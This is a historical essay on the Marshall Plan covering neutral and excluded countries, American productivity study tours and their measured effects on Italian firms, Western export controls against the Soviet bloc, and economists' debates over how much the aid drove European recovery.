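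Tito accepted American weapons but did not follow American foreign policy. He began to make peace with Moscow in 1955, and in 1957 he recognised communist East Germany. TIME's *The Cold Eye* reported that the exasperated State Department was "reappraising" an aid programme that had cost more than $1.5 billion since 1948, though aid already on its way would continue. American law did not require Yugoslavia to be an ally, and recognising East Germany did not make it a Soviet satellite. The statute in Counsel Stack's *Assistance to Yugoslavia* required the president to satisfy himself that Yugoslavia was still independent, that it was taking no part in a communist conquest of the world, and that the aid served American security.

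### Sweden, Switzerland and Ireland

The neutral states accepted the invitation as an economic one. In their replies, one or two of the fourteen governments hoped that the Paris conference would avoid political discussions, and insisted that it leave national trade plans alone. Clayton's demand for a permanent organisation that summer showed that these fears had some basis, although the diplomatic correspondent of The Times thought them groundless because the governments were only going to take stock of what they had and needed. The OEEC normally took decisions by unanimous agreement, however, so a neutral member could block a measure that threatened its neutrality.

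Sweden would have preferred a body that included the Soviet Union. Gunnar Myrdal, its former trade minister, now headed the United Nations' economic commission for Europe, and he went to Moscow in June 1947 to offer the commission as a place to discuss recovery. He warned that a Soviet refusal would clear the way for a Western bloc. He met Molotov but not Stalin, and the visit changed nothing. Myrdal had already told the Swedish foreign minister, Östen Undén, that the Americans really wanted a Western European grouping and were keeping the offer open to Moscow for the sake of Britain and France. Sweden joined anyway because it was short of dollars and its main customers were joining too. It received $107 million and signed a bilateral agreement that contained no military promise. It stayed out of NATO when Norway and Denmark joined in 1949.

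Switzerland stated that it would accept no obligation that conflicted with its neutrality and that it kept the right to make its own trade agreements. Because it took no dollar aid, it did not have to set up a counterpart fund or host an American mission.

The Irish prime minister, Éamon de Valera, accepted the invitation to Paris "with pleasure" (*Letter from Éamon de Valera to Baron Begougne de Juniac*, 1947) and sent his deputy, Seán Lemass. Ireland received $147.5 million, most of it in loans. Its neutrality had more to do with Britain than with the Soviet Union. In 1949 it declined to join NATO, arguing that membership would mean accepting British rule over Northern Ireland, but it stayed in the recovery programme.

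Keeping economic aid separate from military commitments became harder once American aid began to support rearmament, but Sweden and Ireland soon left the programme. The United States also pressed the neutrals to limit their exports to the Soviet bloc.

### Austria under four armies

Austria was under occupation in 1947 and had no neutrality to protect. The United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each occupied a zone and kept troops in Vienna, but unlike Germany, Austria had a single elected government that all four recognised. Under a 1946 agreement, its ordinary laws took effect unless all four powers objected, so the Soviet commander could not veto them alone. The government accepted the invitation to Paris, and Soviet officials in Vienna protested but could not stop it.

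Food aid went to all of Austria, but investment was more delicate because the Soviet Union had seized hundreds of factories and the oilfields in its zone as German property. The ECA kept its aid away from those firms and put most industrial money into the western zones, including the steelworks at Linz and the hydroelectric dams at Kaprun. American officials feared that Moscow might seize anything they built in the east. Their caution widened the gap between eastern and western Austria.

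Marshall aid to Austria came to almost $100 for each of its seven million people, much more per person than Britain or France received. The four occupying powers withdrew in 1955, after Austria promised Moscow permanent neutrality. By then Austria's trade and industry were firmly tied to the West, so the Soviet Union gained little beyond a ban on Austria joining military alliances.

### Portugal's change of mind and Spain's exclusion

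Portugal told the 1947 Paris conference that it needed no dollars. Its ruler, António de Oliveira Salazar, distrusted American influence, especially in the Portuguese colonies. Imports and poor harvests then ran down the country's reserves, and in 1948 he asked for aid after all. Portugal received $51 million. It became a founding member of NATO in 1949, although it was a dictatorship.

Britain and France left Spain off the invitation list because Francisco Franco had come to power with German and Italian help. The House tried without success to add Spain in 1948, but military needs later changed American policy. Congress voted Spain a loan of $62.5 million in 1950, and in 1953 Franco let the United States build bases in return for economic and military aid.

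### Aid without membership

Stalin seems to have objected more to the joint programme than to American credit. According to the minutes that Kaplan and Mastný published, he told the Czechoslovak ministers on 9 July 1947 that Poland had said it would take American credits if it could negotiate directly with Washington. He was suggesting how they might word a refusal. Finland was doing much the same as Poland proposed. Its loans were small, came from a bank and did not require it to open its economy to a committee in Paris. The comparison has limits, because Stalin already had a treaty covering Finland's territory when the later loans arrived, and he might have reacted differently to a loan of several hundred million dollars to Prague.

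Yugoslavia is weaker evidence that wealth can pull a country out of a rival bloc, because Stalin expelled Tito before the Americans had offered him anything. American money probably helped Tito survive the Soviet bloc's boycott. Washington mainly wanted him to stay independent, so it could get what it wanted while asking for little. Larger demands might have driven him back to Moscow or given his opponents at home a reason to remove him.

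In the table below, the Marshall Plan figures come from the Congressional Research Service.

| Country | Position on the plan | American aid | Alignment by the end of 1955 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Refused under Soviet pressure | Export-Import Bank credits, $135 million authorised by the end of 1948, including earlier loans | Outside both blocs, with a Soviet defence treaty |
| Yugoslavia | Refused | About $500 million economic and nearly $1 billion military, after 1948 | Communist and independent, with a pact with Greece and Turkey |
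| Sweden | Member | $107 million | Neutral |
| Switzerland | OEEC member, took no aid | None | Neutral |
| Ireland | Member | $147.5 million, mostly loans | Outside NATO |
| Austria | Member while under occupation | $678 million | Neutral by its own constitutional law |
| Portugal | Member, declined aid until 1948 | $51 million | NATO |
| Spain | Not invited | None from the plan, then a loan in 1950 and aid for bases from 1953 | Outside NATO, with American bases |

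## Sharing American know-how while restricting trade with the East

The Economic Cooperation Administration (ECA), which ran the Marshall Plan, spent a small part of its money teaching European firms American methods. Member countries could send teams to see how Americans ran their steel-rolling mills, and a team of British steelmakers did so in May and June 1951. Over the same years, Washington pressed member countries to keep advanced goods away from the Soviet bloc. American officials also argued for months over whether to sell one steel-rolling mill to Tito's Yugoslavia, which was communist but outside the bloc.

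### Why American workers produced more

James Silberman worked on productivity at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). In an interview for the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training, he recalled a stream of visitors from England, France and elsewhere asking why American productivity was about three times Europe's. In May 1948, the BLS sent him and a colleague to find out. They visited 35 factories in England and 16 in France.

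Silberman thought Europe had fallen far behind before the war, mainly because of how managers organised production, though many Europeans blamed the war itself. *BLS and the Marshall Plan* (Wasser and Dolfman, 2005) reports that later visits to 200 factories in six countries supported his view. European science was at least as advanced as American science, but European factories made less use of it. Laszlo Rostas, an economist in Britain, had independently estimated that an American factory worker produced more than twice as much as a British one in the late 1930s.

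The agency welcomed this because it was trying to save dollars. European firms widened the dollar gap when they bought new American machines, but they could improve their factory layouts with hardly any foreign currency.

The ECA's labour adviser, Sol Ozer, wrote in December 1948 that a few American experts in France would not fix the basic problem. He thought a few thousand of the brighter French managers and engineers might start "a revolution in technique" if they saw American factories like their own. Study tours became the best-known part of the programme. A team of 12 to 17 people with different jobs in one industry toured American plants and wrote a report for firms at home. The ECA also sent American engineers to Europe and set up productivity centres in almost every member country.

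The BLS wrote 48 Factory Performance Reports for the programme. Each described one American plant and listed the hours of work each department and important operation needed to make one unit of a product. A European manager could compare these with the hours in his own factory and see which department was slow.

Technical assistance was cheap. By the end of 1951 the ECA had spent a little over $30 million on it, less than half of one percent of Marshall Plan aid, according to the Congressional Research Service. More than 6,000 Europeans had travelled to the United States by then. The programme outlived the ECA, and by March 1957 nearly 19,000 had made the trip and nearly 15,000 American specialists had worked abroad. An official American estimate put direct aid for these projects at about $60 million from 1948 to 1957. Wasser and Dolfman also give a total of $300 million, one-third of it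 from the United States, which probably covers more activities.

Silberman had found French managers unwilling to visit one another's plants or receive visitors, because they were guarding trade secrets. The American tours began to change this before the teams left France, as members visited each other's factories, most of them for the first time. Three years into the plan, about 700 French specialists had made the trip to America.

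Silberman later credited the programme with raising the growth of labour productivity in Western European industry from about 1 percent a year to 4 percent or more. He was judging his own work, and European industry also got new equipment, more raw materials and larger markets in those years. He also wrote that individual firms commonly raised productivity by 25 to 50 percent within a year with little or no investment.

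### British employers and the American advice

Hoffman and Cripps set up the Anglo-American Council on Productivity in 1948, and it sent 66 teams to the United States. The British government left the British half of the council to two employers' federations and the Trades Union Congress (TUC). *Institutional Stability in Management Practice and Industrial Relations* (Clark 1999) uses the papers of these three organisations to show what became of the advice the teams brought back.

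The teams mostly found fault with British management. They recommended more machinery, fewer varieties of each product, longer production runs and proper cost accounting. Norman Kipping, who ran the Federation of British Industries, had assured trade associations that the Americans would not interfere with the British section. The employers there argued that Britain had to export as much as it could immediately, and that installing new production lines would stop work for months and use up scarce dollars and steel. British firms were also mostly small, with only about 60 plants employing more than 5,000 people, and they sold many versions of a product to many markets.

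The Federation planned to display the best existing British practice, adjusted in light of American experience, at regional conferences. By September 1948 the British section had also removed industrial relations from its agenda, although the Americans considered formal bargaining between managers and unions inside each workplace part of their method. Many British employers did not want such bargaining because it would have strengthened the unions there.

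The TUC generally supported the council but doubted that British workers could catch up without much more investment in machinery. It complained that the British section was directing the findings at top managers. It sent its own missions to America to look at work study, the timing and analysis of jobs, and pointed out that many American firms did not bargain with unions in the way the council's reports described.

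The economic historians Broadberry and Crafts blame the unions for the council's small effect, because multiple unions and restrictive practices kept managers from adopting its suggestions. Clark puts more of the blame on employers, and a 1952 draft of the council's own report supports him, stating that employers had met no significant inflexibility from labour in the previous four years. Employers had a reasonable short-term case for not making the reforms, since British industrial output rose by 25 percent between 1948 and 1951 without them. But once the emergency had passed, nobody had the job of carrying out the reforms. In January 1953 a minister told Parliament that the teams' recommendations on training were addressed to industry rather than to the government (Hansard, 1953).

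### An experiment created by a budget cut

The number of visitors does not measure whether the programme worked. The firms that sent managers abroad may have been ambitious ones that would have grown anyway. *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (Giorcelli, 2016) avoids this problem by studying Italy, where the United States cut the programme after firms had already applied.

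Italian and American officials chose five regions for a pilot: Lombardy, Veneto, Tuscany, Campania and Sicily. Manufacturers there with 10 to 250 employees could apply if they kept a formal balance sheet. Of 6,065 eligible firms, 3,624 applied in the first half of 1951. Applicants could ask for management training, American machines or both, and reviewers rejected only 30 firms.

Managers who received training spent 8 to 12 weeks in the United States. They visited five or six firms, working beside American managers three days a week and attending classes and meetings on the other days. They learned to maintain machinery regularly, plan production around orders, train and supervise workers, and market their products. Francesco Sartori, from a wool mill near Vicenza, told the Americans that Italian workers usually worked twice the hours and finished half the work.

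Firms that asked for machines received a loan at 5.5 percent interest, when the average Italian rate was 9 percent. They could spend it only on specialised American equipment that was not yet sold in Europe. One machine washed and sterilised up to 200 bottles a minute, while a European one washed 50 in three minutes. Engineers and technicians went to America for four to seven weeks to learn to use the machines. American experts then visited all the participating firms for three years.

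In 1952, before the help began, Washington unexpectedly cut the budget. Officials limited the help to one province in each of five regions (Monza, Vicenza, Pisa, Salerno and Palermo), choosing provinces that were neither the richest nor the poorest. Firms elsewhere in those regions had asked for the same help and got nothing.

Giorcelli used these firms as the comparison group and collected balance sheets for both groups from 1946 to 1973. She found that the chosen provinces had not suffered unusual war damage or received unusual amounts of earlier Marshall aid. Firms inside and outside them were similar in size, sales and productivity in 1951 and had grown at similar rates since 1946. She then measured the effect of training as the percentage gap that opened between the two groups. If a trained firm's sales grew from 100 to 285 while an excluded firm's grew from 100 to 200, the effect would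 be 42.5 percent.

The table shows how far participating firms were ahead of firms that had applied for the same thing but were excluded. Productivity here means output after allowing for the labour and capital a firm used.

| Help requested | Applicants | Lead in sales after 1 year | Lead in sales after 15 years | Lead in productivity after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management training | 809 | 7.3% | 42.5% | 52.3% |
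| Machines | 1,190 | Not significant | 10.4% | About 19.5% |
| Both | 1,625 | 9.6% | 60.0% | 86.5% |

These figures come from the 2016 draft and leave out firms that closed within 15 years. Among firms excluded from training, the weakest were more likely to close, so the table probably understates the gains. *How management practices drive firms' performance in the long run*, Giorcelli's summary of her 2019 article for Microeconomic Insights, puts the productivity gain from training at 15 percent within a year and 49.3 percent after 15 years. It also reports that 90 percent of trained firms were still in business after 15 years, against 68 percent of the excluded ones.

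The excluded firms grew too, at about the pace of the Italian economy. Some of the measured productivity may reflect higher prices rather than better production, because balance sheets record money, not goods. When Giorcelli allowed for firms' pricing power, the effects shrank but followed the same pattern. With only five provinces chosen, a local boom could also explain the results, but this is unlikely because firms that had not applied did about equally well inside and outside those provinces.

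The results apply to firms that wanted help. Applicants averaged 59 employees, while non-applicants averaged 32 and were less productive. The firms that most needed the training were apparently the least likely to apply for it.

### Why training outlasted machines

In the draft's figures, the machine buyers' productivity lead over excluded firms stopped growing after about ten years, but they kept it. The trained firms' lead was still growing after 15 years. The summary's conclusion that firms with new machines were no better off than excluded firms in the long run is therefore too strong.

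A bottle-washing machine speeds up bottle-washing by a fixed amount as soon as it is running, but it does not help the owner decide what to buy next. Firms that received only machines increased their investment when they bought them and did not increase it further.

Training also changed firms' later decisions. More than 90 percent of the trained firms adopted the American practices within three years and were still using them 15 years later. Better results made it easier for them to borrow, and they used the credit to buy their own equipment. Over the 15 years they raised their investment rate by 43.5 percent, were 29 percent more likely to hire managers with degrees, and spent a larger share of their money on training workers. In an article for ProMarket, Giorcelli reports that firms receiving both training and machines gained 12.1 percent more productivity than the sum of the separate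 effects.

The American planners had expected visiting managers to spread what they learned, but rival firms in Italy copied little of it. Italian managers rarely changed employers, and 88 percent of those who went to America were at the same firm 15 years later. They also had no reason to explain their methods to competitors.

### Section 117(d) and the lists

While the ECA was planning its first study tours, the United States was restricting its own trade with the East. From 1 March 1948, every American shipment to the Soviet Union or its satellites needed an individual licence, even if the goods were plentiful in America, according to the *Memorandum Prepared in the Department of Commerce*. The rule did not stop European firms from selling the same goods there.

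In section 117(d) of the 1948 act, Congress told the ECA's administrator to refuse, as far as practicable, to supply a member with materials for products bound for a non-member European country if the United States would not license those products for export there on security grounds. If France wanted American steel to make bearings for Poland, and Washington would have refused to license bearings for Poland, Hoffman, the administrator, was supposed to withhold the steel.

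France could get around the rule by making Poland's bearings from French steel and using the American steel at home. To stop the sale, Washington needed the French government to ban the export of the bearings. The Americans therefore drew up two lists of goods and asked the Europeans to adopt them. List 1A named goods that nobody should sell to the Soviet bloc, and list 1B named goods whose sale to the bloc should be restricted.

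European governments moved slowly. They had counted on buying grain, timber and coal from Eastern Europe because they could pay without dollars, and the Eastern Europeans wanted machinery in return. In March 1949 Harold Wilson, the president of the Board of Trade, told Parliament that Britain had discussed section 117(d) with the Americans many times over nine or ten months (Hansard, 1949).

According to an American telegram from that year, published by the U.S. State Department, Britain delayed formal controls because it hoped to get other governments to agree on a common list first. Its own list was shorter than list 1A, and publishing it would have limited what the ECA could get the others to accept. Britain also worried that acting before its neighbours would weaken its competitive position in trade talks with Eastern countries. That concern would have applied to every other member too,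 since a country that banned an export alone lost the order to a competitor.

### CoCom and the Battle Act

In November 1949 the United States and six Western European countries agreed to coordinate their export controls. Their committee, CoCom, started work in Paris in January 1950, and other NATO members and West Germany soon joined. CoCom had no treaty, met in secret and made decisions unanimously. It kept one list of banned goods, one of goods that members could sell in limited quantities and one of goods to watch. The banned goods included arms, atomic materials and equipment with military uses, such as advanced machine tools and radar. The lists grew after the Korean War began.

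Many members of Congress thought the allies were still selling too much to the Soviet bloc. A clause in an appropriations act of June 1951 barred economic aid to any country that sold the bloc arms, anything usable in making them, or any article that the United States refused to ship there. Each recipient had to certify every month that it had sold none of these. The National Security Council could allow exceptions, as Truman explained in a statement published by the Truman Library (1951). The last category would have tied the allies to export bans that Washington made without consulting them.

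In October Congress replaced the clause with the Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act, known as the Battle Act after its sponsor, Representative Laurie Battle of Alabama. It covered arms, atomic materials, petroleum, strategic transport equipment and the goods most important for making weapons. A country that knowingly allowed such exports would lose American aid. The president could continue the aid if stopping it would harm American security, unless the exports were arms or atomic materials.

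Presidents used this exception repeatedly, and no country lost its aid under the act. In July 1952 Denmark delivered a tanker to the Soviet Union under a contract it had signed before the act, and Truman let Danish aid continue. Cutting off Denmark would have weakened NATO, which the embargo was supposed to protect. The law probably still helped American negotiators in Paris, who could say that Congress was less patient than they were. After the Korean armistice Britain pressed for looser controls, and CoCom shortened its lists considerably in August 1954.

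American exports to the Soviet Union fell from about $149 million in 1947 to less than $1 million in 1950. Western Europe kept trading with the East, but well below the prewar level. The controls explain only part of that shortfall, because Moscow had been turning Eastern Europe's trade towards itself since 1945, and the region's new factories and growing cities consumed coal and food that it had once exported. Nobody can say exactly how much each cause contributed. The Swedish economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson, who published a study of the embargo in 1968, thought it had done little to slow the Soviet economy or rearmament.

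### Did the sharing depend on the denial?

In the early years, the United States relied on aid to get Western Europe to restrict trade with the East. Section 117(d) and the Battle Act had force only because European governments wanted American supplies. Marshall dollars also bought the grain and coal that Western Europe could no longer get from the East, which made the lost trade easier to bear. But CoCom lasted until 1994, four decades after the Marshall Plan, so its members must also have had other reasons for keeping it. The main one was probably fear of the Soviet Union after the attack on South Korea.

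Sharing know-how depended much less on restricting trade, because little of what was shared was secret. The study tours taught cost accounting, factory layout and marketing, and the ECA was posting technical magazines that anyone could subscribe to. In 1952 the teams travelling to America included one on plastics moulding and another on milk utilisation, according to Hansard (1952). The embargo may still have helped in Congress, where it would have been hard to defend a programme that let American technology reach the Soviet Union through France.

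The export controls also gave Washington something to offer countries outside the plan. Relaxing them for Yugoslavia cost American taxpayers almost nothing, and the steel mill was valuable to Tito partly because his former allies could not buy one.

Washington could stop machinery shipments, but it could not take back what managers had already learned. The Soviet Union had the same problem with China. In the 1950s it helped China build 156 large industrial projects, supplying equipment and training engineers and production supervisors. Giorcelli and Li, in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, followed the plants for more than four decades and found that the training had permanent effects. Moscow withdrew its experts in 1960 after the two governments quarrelled, but the Chinese engineers they had trained kept running the plants.

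## How much the money did for European recovery

Industrial output in the Marshall Plan countries rose 55 percent between 1947 and 1951, when most of the American aid arrived. Early writers mostly assumed that the aid had caused the recovery. Charles Mee's popular history (1984) describes Europe's largest tyre factory, in Birmingham, reopening after shipments of carbon black arrived, which put 10,000 people back to work. In another story, a bicycle firm had plenty of kroner but no dollars, and $1,200 of American ball bearings saved it from closing. The American political scientist Hadley Arkes wrote in 1972 that the aid had produced three or four times its value, though he did not explain how. The economists De Long and Eichengreen (1991) collected such accounts in *The Marshall Plan: History's Most Successful Structural Adjustment Program* and called them the folk image of the plan.

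### Milward's objection

Alan Milward, a British economic historian, rejected this image in *The Reconstruction of Western Europe, 1945–51* (1984). He argued that most recipients were already recovering fast by 1947 and that the aid was too small to speed them up much. He thought the crisis of 1947 was a payments crisis caused by the recovery itself, because governments were rebuilding so ambitiously that they imported more than they exported and ran out of dollars.

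Figures in Eichengreen and Uzan (1992), *The Marshall Plan*, show that European industry was growing about as fast before the plan as after it began. Industrial output in Europe, excluding the Soviet Union, rose 15 percent between 1946 and 1947, before the plan, then 16 percent the next year and 14 percent the year after. Outside Germany, output stalled for much of 1947, which is why people at the time thought recovery had stopped, but the average for the year was 14 percent above 1946. But Europe did have a serious payments problem. Its overseas deficit on goods and services was $7.4 billion in 1947, and it covered part of this by transferring about $2.7 billion in gold and dollar balances to the United States, which it could not do for long.

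However, growth before 1948 is a poor guide to how Europe would have done without help, because the United States was already sending more aid per year than it did under the plan. De Long and Eichengreen concede that this earlier aid may have sped up reconstruction considerably, but leave it out of their study. Milward's case is therefore stronger against the Marshall Plan than against American aid in general.

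The countries that received the most aid did not reliably grow the fastest. The aid shares below come from Crafts (2011), *The Marshall Plan: A Reality Check*, and the output figures from Eichengreen and Uzan.

| Country | Aid per year, 1948–51 (% of GDP) | Industrial output 1947 (1938 = 100) | Industrial output 1951 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 5.7 | 55 | 148 | 169% |
| Netherlands | 4.0 | 94 | 147 | 56% |
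| Norway | 2.5 | 115 | 153 | 33% |
| Italy | 2.3 | 93 | 143 | 54% |
| France | 2.2 | 99 | 138 | 39% |
| Denmark | 2.2 | 119 | 160 | 34% |
| United Kingdom | 1.8 | 110 | 145 | 32% |
| West Germany | 1.5 | 34 | 106 | 212% |
| Sweden | 0.4 | 142 | 172 | 21% |

Austria received a lot of aid relative to the size of its economy and recovered quickly, which fits the popular image of the Marshall Plan, but West Germany also recovered quickly with relatively little aid. Output in both countries had fallen far below prewar levels, which probably explains their fast recoveries better than the amount of aid does.

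### From dollars to growth

De Long and Eichengreen worked out how much growth the aid could have produced by paying for investment. An imaginary country with a national income of $10 billion a year illustrates their reasoning.

1. Aid came to a little under 3 percent of the recipients' income. At 3 percent, the country receives $300 million a year.
2. About 35 cents of each aid dollar became extra investment, which makes $105 million, or roughly 1 percent of income.
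3. Each extra dollar of investment raised output by about 50 cents the following year. The country gains some $50 million, so its growth rate rises by half a percentage point.
4. After four years of this, its income is about 2 percent higher than it would have been.

The second and third steps rest on Eichengreen and Uzan's statistical estimates. The share of the money that became investment looks low because most of the money bought food, fuel and raw materials, and only 17 percent went to machinery, vehicles and miscellaneous goods. The share is higher than 17 percent because a country that receives free wheat can spend some of its own money on machines.

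A return of 50 percent a year is very generous. Crafts uses a more conventional calculation, in which the stock of capital is worth two years' income and a 1 percent rise in that stock raises output by 0.35 percent. If every dollar of aid worth 2 percent of income had gone into investment, growth would have risen by 0.35 points a year. If only 36 cents of each dollar did, as Eichengreen and Uzan estimate, the increase would have been about 0.13 points. The gain over four years then lies between half a percent and 2 percent of national income. A gain of that size is worth having but cannot account for the boom.

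Most of the repair to Western Europe's railways was over long before the first Marshall Plan shipment, so aid probably did little for recovery by restoring transport. By the last quarter of 1946, the railways were loading 97 percent as much freight as in 1938. In the British zone of Germany, trains could use only 1,000 of 13,000 kilometres of track when the war ended, but 12,000 by June 1946.

The tyre factory and the bicycle firm illustrate a third possibility, that shortages of a few imports were limiting much of Europe's production. De Long and Eichengreen tested this on coal, the most serious shortage. Western Europe bought about 7 percent of its coal from the United States during the plan. If half the economy depended on coal and could neither save it nor switch to another fuel, losing those imports would have cut output by 3.5 percent. For Italy, they used American aid officials' table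 of what each of 16 industries bought from the others in 1950. They estimated that without American coal, industry would have produced 6.8 percent less and transport 7.3 percent less, and national output would have fallen by 3.2 percent of one year's total. These are upper limits, because a government short of dollars would have cut imports of consumer goods before it let factories stop.

The economist Martin Hellwig, commenting on Eichengreen and Uzan's paper when it was published, thought that national totals hid the special value of dollars. Belgium, for example, could not pay for raw materials from overseas with what it earned by selling coal and steel to its neighbours. An aid share of 2 or 3 percent therefore understates what the aid was worth to a country that had run out of dollars. De Long and Eichengreen answer that firms and governments would have found substitutes, so all the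 shortages together would have cost less than their estimate for coal. But they say this holds only if markets were working, and in 1947 many were not.

### Goods that stayed off the market

Governments were holding prices below what buyers would pay, and sellers expected prices to rise or money to become worthless. France cut prices by decree at the start of 1947 and ordered a second cut in March. At the end of 1948, 14 of 21 European countries still rationed bread. Farmers held back their grain, as Marshall had complained at Harvard, and manufacturers kept goods in their warehouses. Eichengreen and Uzan call this a marketing crisis and have some evidence for it beyond Marshall's speech. French food prices had risen faster than other prices well before the harsh winter, and they fell back after the plan's announcement, although there was no good news about the harvest. France had as many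 cattle in early 1947 as before the war, yet meat stayed scarce. Italian firms added 9 billion lire to their stocks of goods in 1947 and reduced them by 1 billion in 1948.

Most economists would have prescribed freeing prices, balancing the budget and ending the printing of money, but somebody had to accept a loss first. Eichengreen and Uzan borrow an explanation from the economists Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen, who compare such a situation to a war of attrition. Each group knows that inflation is hurting everyone but holds out, hoping another will give in first and bear most of the loss.

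If workers, employers, pensioners and ministries together claim 107.5 for every 100 the country produces, and the government prints money to cover the difference, prices rise. Aid worth 2.5 reduces what the groups must give up from 7.5 to 5. If their claims add up to only 105, the aid halves what they must give up, from 5 to 2.5. Aid worth 2.5 percent of output paid for few factories, but it could make a settlement much easier to reach.

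The timing fits this theory only partly. Communist ministers left the French and Italian governments in May 1947, before Marshall spoke. Eichengreen and Uzan connect their departure, and the tighter budgets that followed, with the plan's announcement, but at most the prospect of aid helped the new governments keep to their policies. Donato Menichella, the governor of the Bank of Italy, said that interim aid and the prospect of the plan had made stable prices possible. Crafts finds the theory plausible but hard to prove.

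### Aid in exchange for reform

De Long and Eichengreen give more weight to the conditions attached to the aid. They call the plan a structural adjustment program, the World Bank's term for lending to governments that agree to free their markets and balance their budgets. In their view, the aid mattered because it moved European governments towards markets, stable money and open trade, and gave them enough dollars to do so without a slump.

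The evidence of American pressure is mixed. Britain lost its allotment of American timber after the government began building public housing. De Long and Eichengreen write that the United States also pressed Britain's Labour government to delay and shrink its nationalisation of industry, while Crafts sees no serious attempt to dissuade it. Eichengreen and Uzan list seven American demands on French policy between 1948 and 1950. France responded to six of them, for example by raising taxes or limiting government borrowing from the central bank, but it seldom did all that Washington asked.

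De Long and Eichengreen use Argentina to show what Europe might have become without this influence. In 1929 Argentina had about as many motor vehicles per person as France or Germany. After the war Juan Perón's government raised urban wages, regulated foreign trade and had state agencies buy crops at low prices. Farmers produced less and townspeople ate more, so by the early 1950s the real value of exports was only 60 percent of its late-1930s level. The government then used its scarce foreign currency to keep existing factories running, which left little for new machines. By 1960 Argentina's income per person had fallen behind Italy's and was less than two-thirds of the French or West German level. Western Europe had the same conditions in 1947, including militant urban workers, economic nationalism and officials accustomed to rationing.

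The comparison suggests that bad policy would have cost Europe far more than 2 percent of its income. But it cannot show that the Marshall Plan prevented such a policy, because the country that got no aid differed from Europe in many other ways. De Long and Eichengreen write that support for markets was already widespread in Western Europe and that the plan "at most tipped the balance". They find it intriguing that the economies where Washington had the most influence grew fastest, with West Germany first, France and Italy next, and Britain last. But West Germany had also fallen furthest in the war, so it had the most ground to recover.

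### A test across sixteen countries

Eichengreen and Uzan estimated the aid's effect on growth using yearly data from 1948 to the mid-1950s for 16 industrial countries, ten of which received Marshall Plan aid. They compared each country's growth with the aid it had received the previous year, allowing for how poor the country was compared with the United States, how far it had recovered since 1938, and how much it traded. They used the previous year's aid because countries in difficulty tended to get more aid, so using the same year's aid would have confused cause and effect.

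Aid worth 2 percent of national income raised investment by 0.7 percent of income the next year. It let countries run slightly larger trade deficits and had no clear effect on government spending. Through these three routes, aid added at most about 0.3 points to annual growth, and less than 0.1 points in one simulation. But in estimates that let aid affect growth directly, the same 2 percent raised growth by one to two points the following year. Austria, whose aid came to 7 percent of its income in 1948, grew an estimated seven points faster.

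They then separated countries by how they used the counterpart funds that matched their grants. Aid worth 2 percent of income raised output by 4.6 percent where the country put a matching amount of counterpart into production, and by 0.3 percent where it did not. Britain used nearly all of its fund to pay off debt, but it also grew slowly for other reasons, which may explain some of that difference. However, leaving out any one country changed the results little.

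In the year after the boost, growth fell back and countries lost about two-thirds of what they had gained. Quarterly industrial figures for the ten main recipients from 1948 to 1955 also show a positive effect at first, followed soon after by a negative one that almost cancelled it. These figures suggest that the aid helped Europe recover sooner but did not leave it with a higher level of output.

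Eichengreen and Uzan inferred by elimination that the direct effect came from the end of the marketing crisis. Their equations contain no measure of hoarding or confidence, so the estimated direct effect would also include the effects of anything else that arrived with the aid. Hellwig pointed out that this included the American commitment to stay in Europe as the Cold War began. Crafts, who also commented on the paper in 1992, suspected that the estimated effect of aid partly reflected war damage, because badly damaged countries got more aid and also had more room to rebound.

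### Trade and wages after 1951

By 2011 Crafts was more confident that the direct effects were positive but modest. He thought the indirect effects were probably larger, and in his survey of two decades of research he focused on two of them, trade and wages.

The trade effect came through the European Payments Union (EPU), which American money had helped to start. Trade within Europe was 2.3 times as large in 1958, the year the union closed, as in 1950, and Eichengreen found that the union accounted for a good part of the increase. According to another study that Crafts cites, European integration had raised incomes by almost 20 percent by the mid-1970s. Only some of that gain can be credited to the Marshall Plan, since it includes the effects of the later common market. Hellwig doubted that the plan did much for European integration in general, but he made an exception for the EPU because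 Marshall Plan money had bought off British resistance to it.

European countries might have freed their trade anyway, perhaps a few years later. Spain, which was in neither the plan nor the union at the start, freed its trade in 1959 with help from the International Monetary Fund. Its income per person then grew almost one percentage point a year faster until the mid-1970s. Spain's exclusion therefore delayed its reforms but did not prevent them.

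Wage restraint might explain why growth continued for two decades after the aid stopped. Western European economies grew 4.8 percent a year between 1953 and 1973, about twice as fast as in any comparable period. De Long and Eichengreen suggest that employers and workers had struck a bargain in which workers limited their wage demands and firms spent the profits on new equipment. Both do better under this bargain, but neither wants to go first. Firms have no money or reason to invest if workers demand all they can get now, and workers have no reason to wait if firms do not invest. Marshall Plan officials rewarded unions and governments for putting productivity before pay, and once firms and workers were cooperating, they had little reason to stop.

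Dutch and British unions did accept slower wage growth in the 1950s, and investment was much higher than between the wars. But Sweden reached a similar bargain without any help from the plan, and in Italy a large supply of underemployed workers from the countryside kept wages down. De Long and Eichengreen call the plan's influence on these bargains vital, but it is the effect with the least evidence, and they list rival explanations, including memories of the 1930s and the fixed exchange rates of the postwar monetary system.

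The Marshall Plan seems to have done better than most later aid, which on average has not raised growth in poor countries. Crafts thinks this is mainly because Western Europe already had educated workers, functioning courts, fairly competent governments and long experience of markets.

### West Germany

German historians have had their own debate about the plan, because in West Germany it overlapped with a currency reform. On 20 June 1948 the western occupation authorities replaced the almost worthless reichsmark with the deutschmark, and Ludwig Erhard, the economic director of the American and British zones, lifted many price controls. Goods appeared in the shops within days. The first Marshall Plan deliveries came only around the end of the year.

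Werner Abelshauser argued in 1975 that neither the reform nor the aid had made much difference. He thought recovery began in mid-1947, once the occupation authorities had repaired the transport system, and that the jump in recorded output in June 1948 was an illusion, because before the reform firms had hidden part of their production from the planners so that they could barter it. He estimated the hidden production from electricity use, which the Allies watched too closely for anyone to misreport, assuming that a given amount of power always went with the same amount of production. With his corrected figures, the jump almost vanished.

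Berger and Ritschl describe how Ritschl tested, in 1985, the claim that firms had merely been hiding output. If they had, electricity production should have shown no break in June 1948, while recorded output per unit of electricity should have jumped. Ritschl found that electricity production jumped and that output per unit of electricity did not, once he allowed for a steady rise in productivity. The French zone got the new currency at the same time but kept its controls longer. Its recorded output did not jump, and it caught up with the other zones in mid-1949, about when it had lifted as many controls as they had. The evidence therefore suggests that the reforms did raise output, though they cannot explain why output had already picked up in the autumn of 1947.

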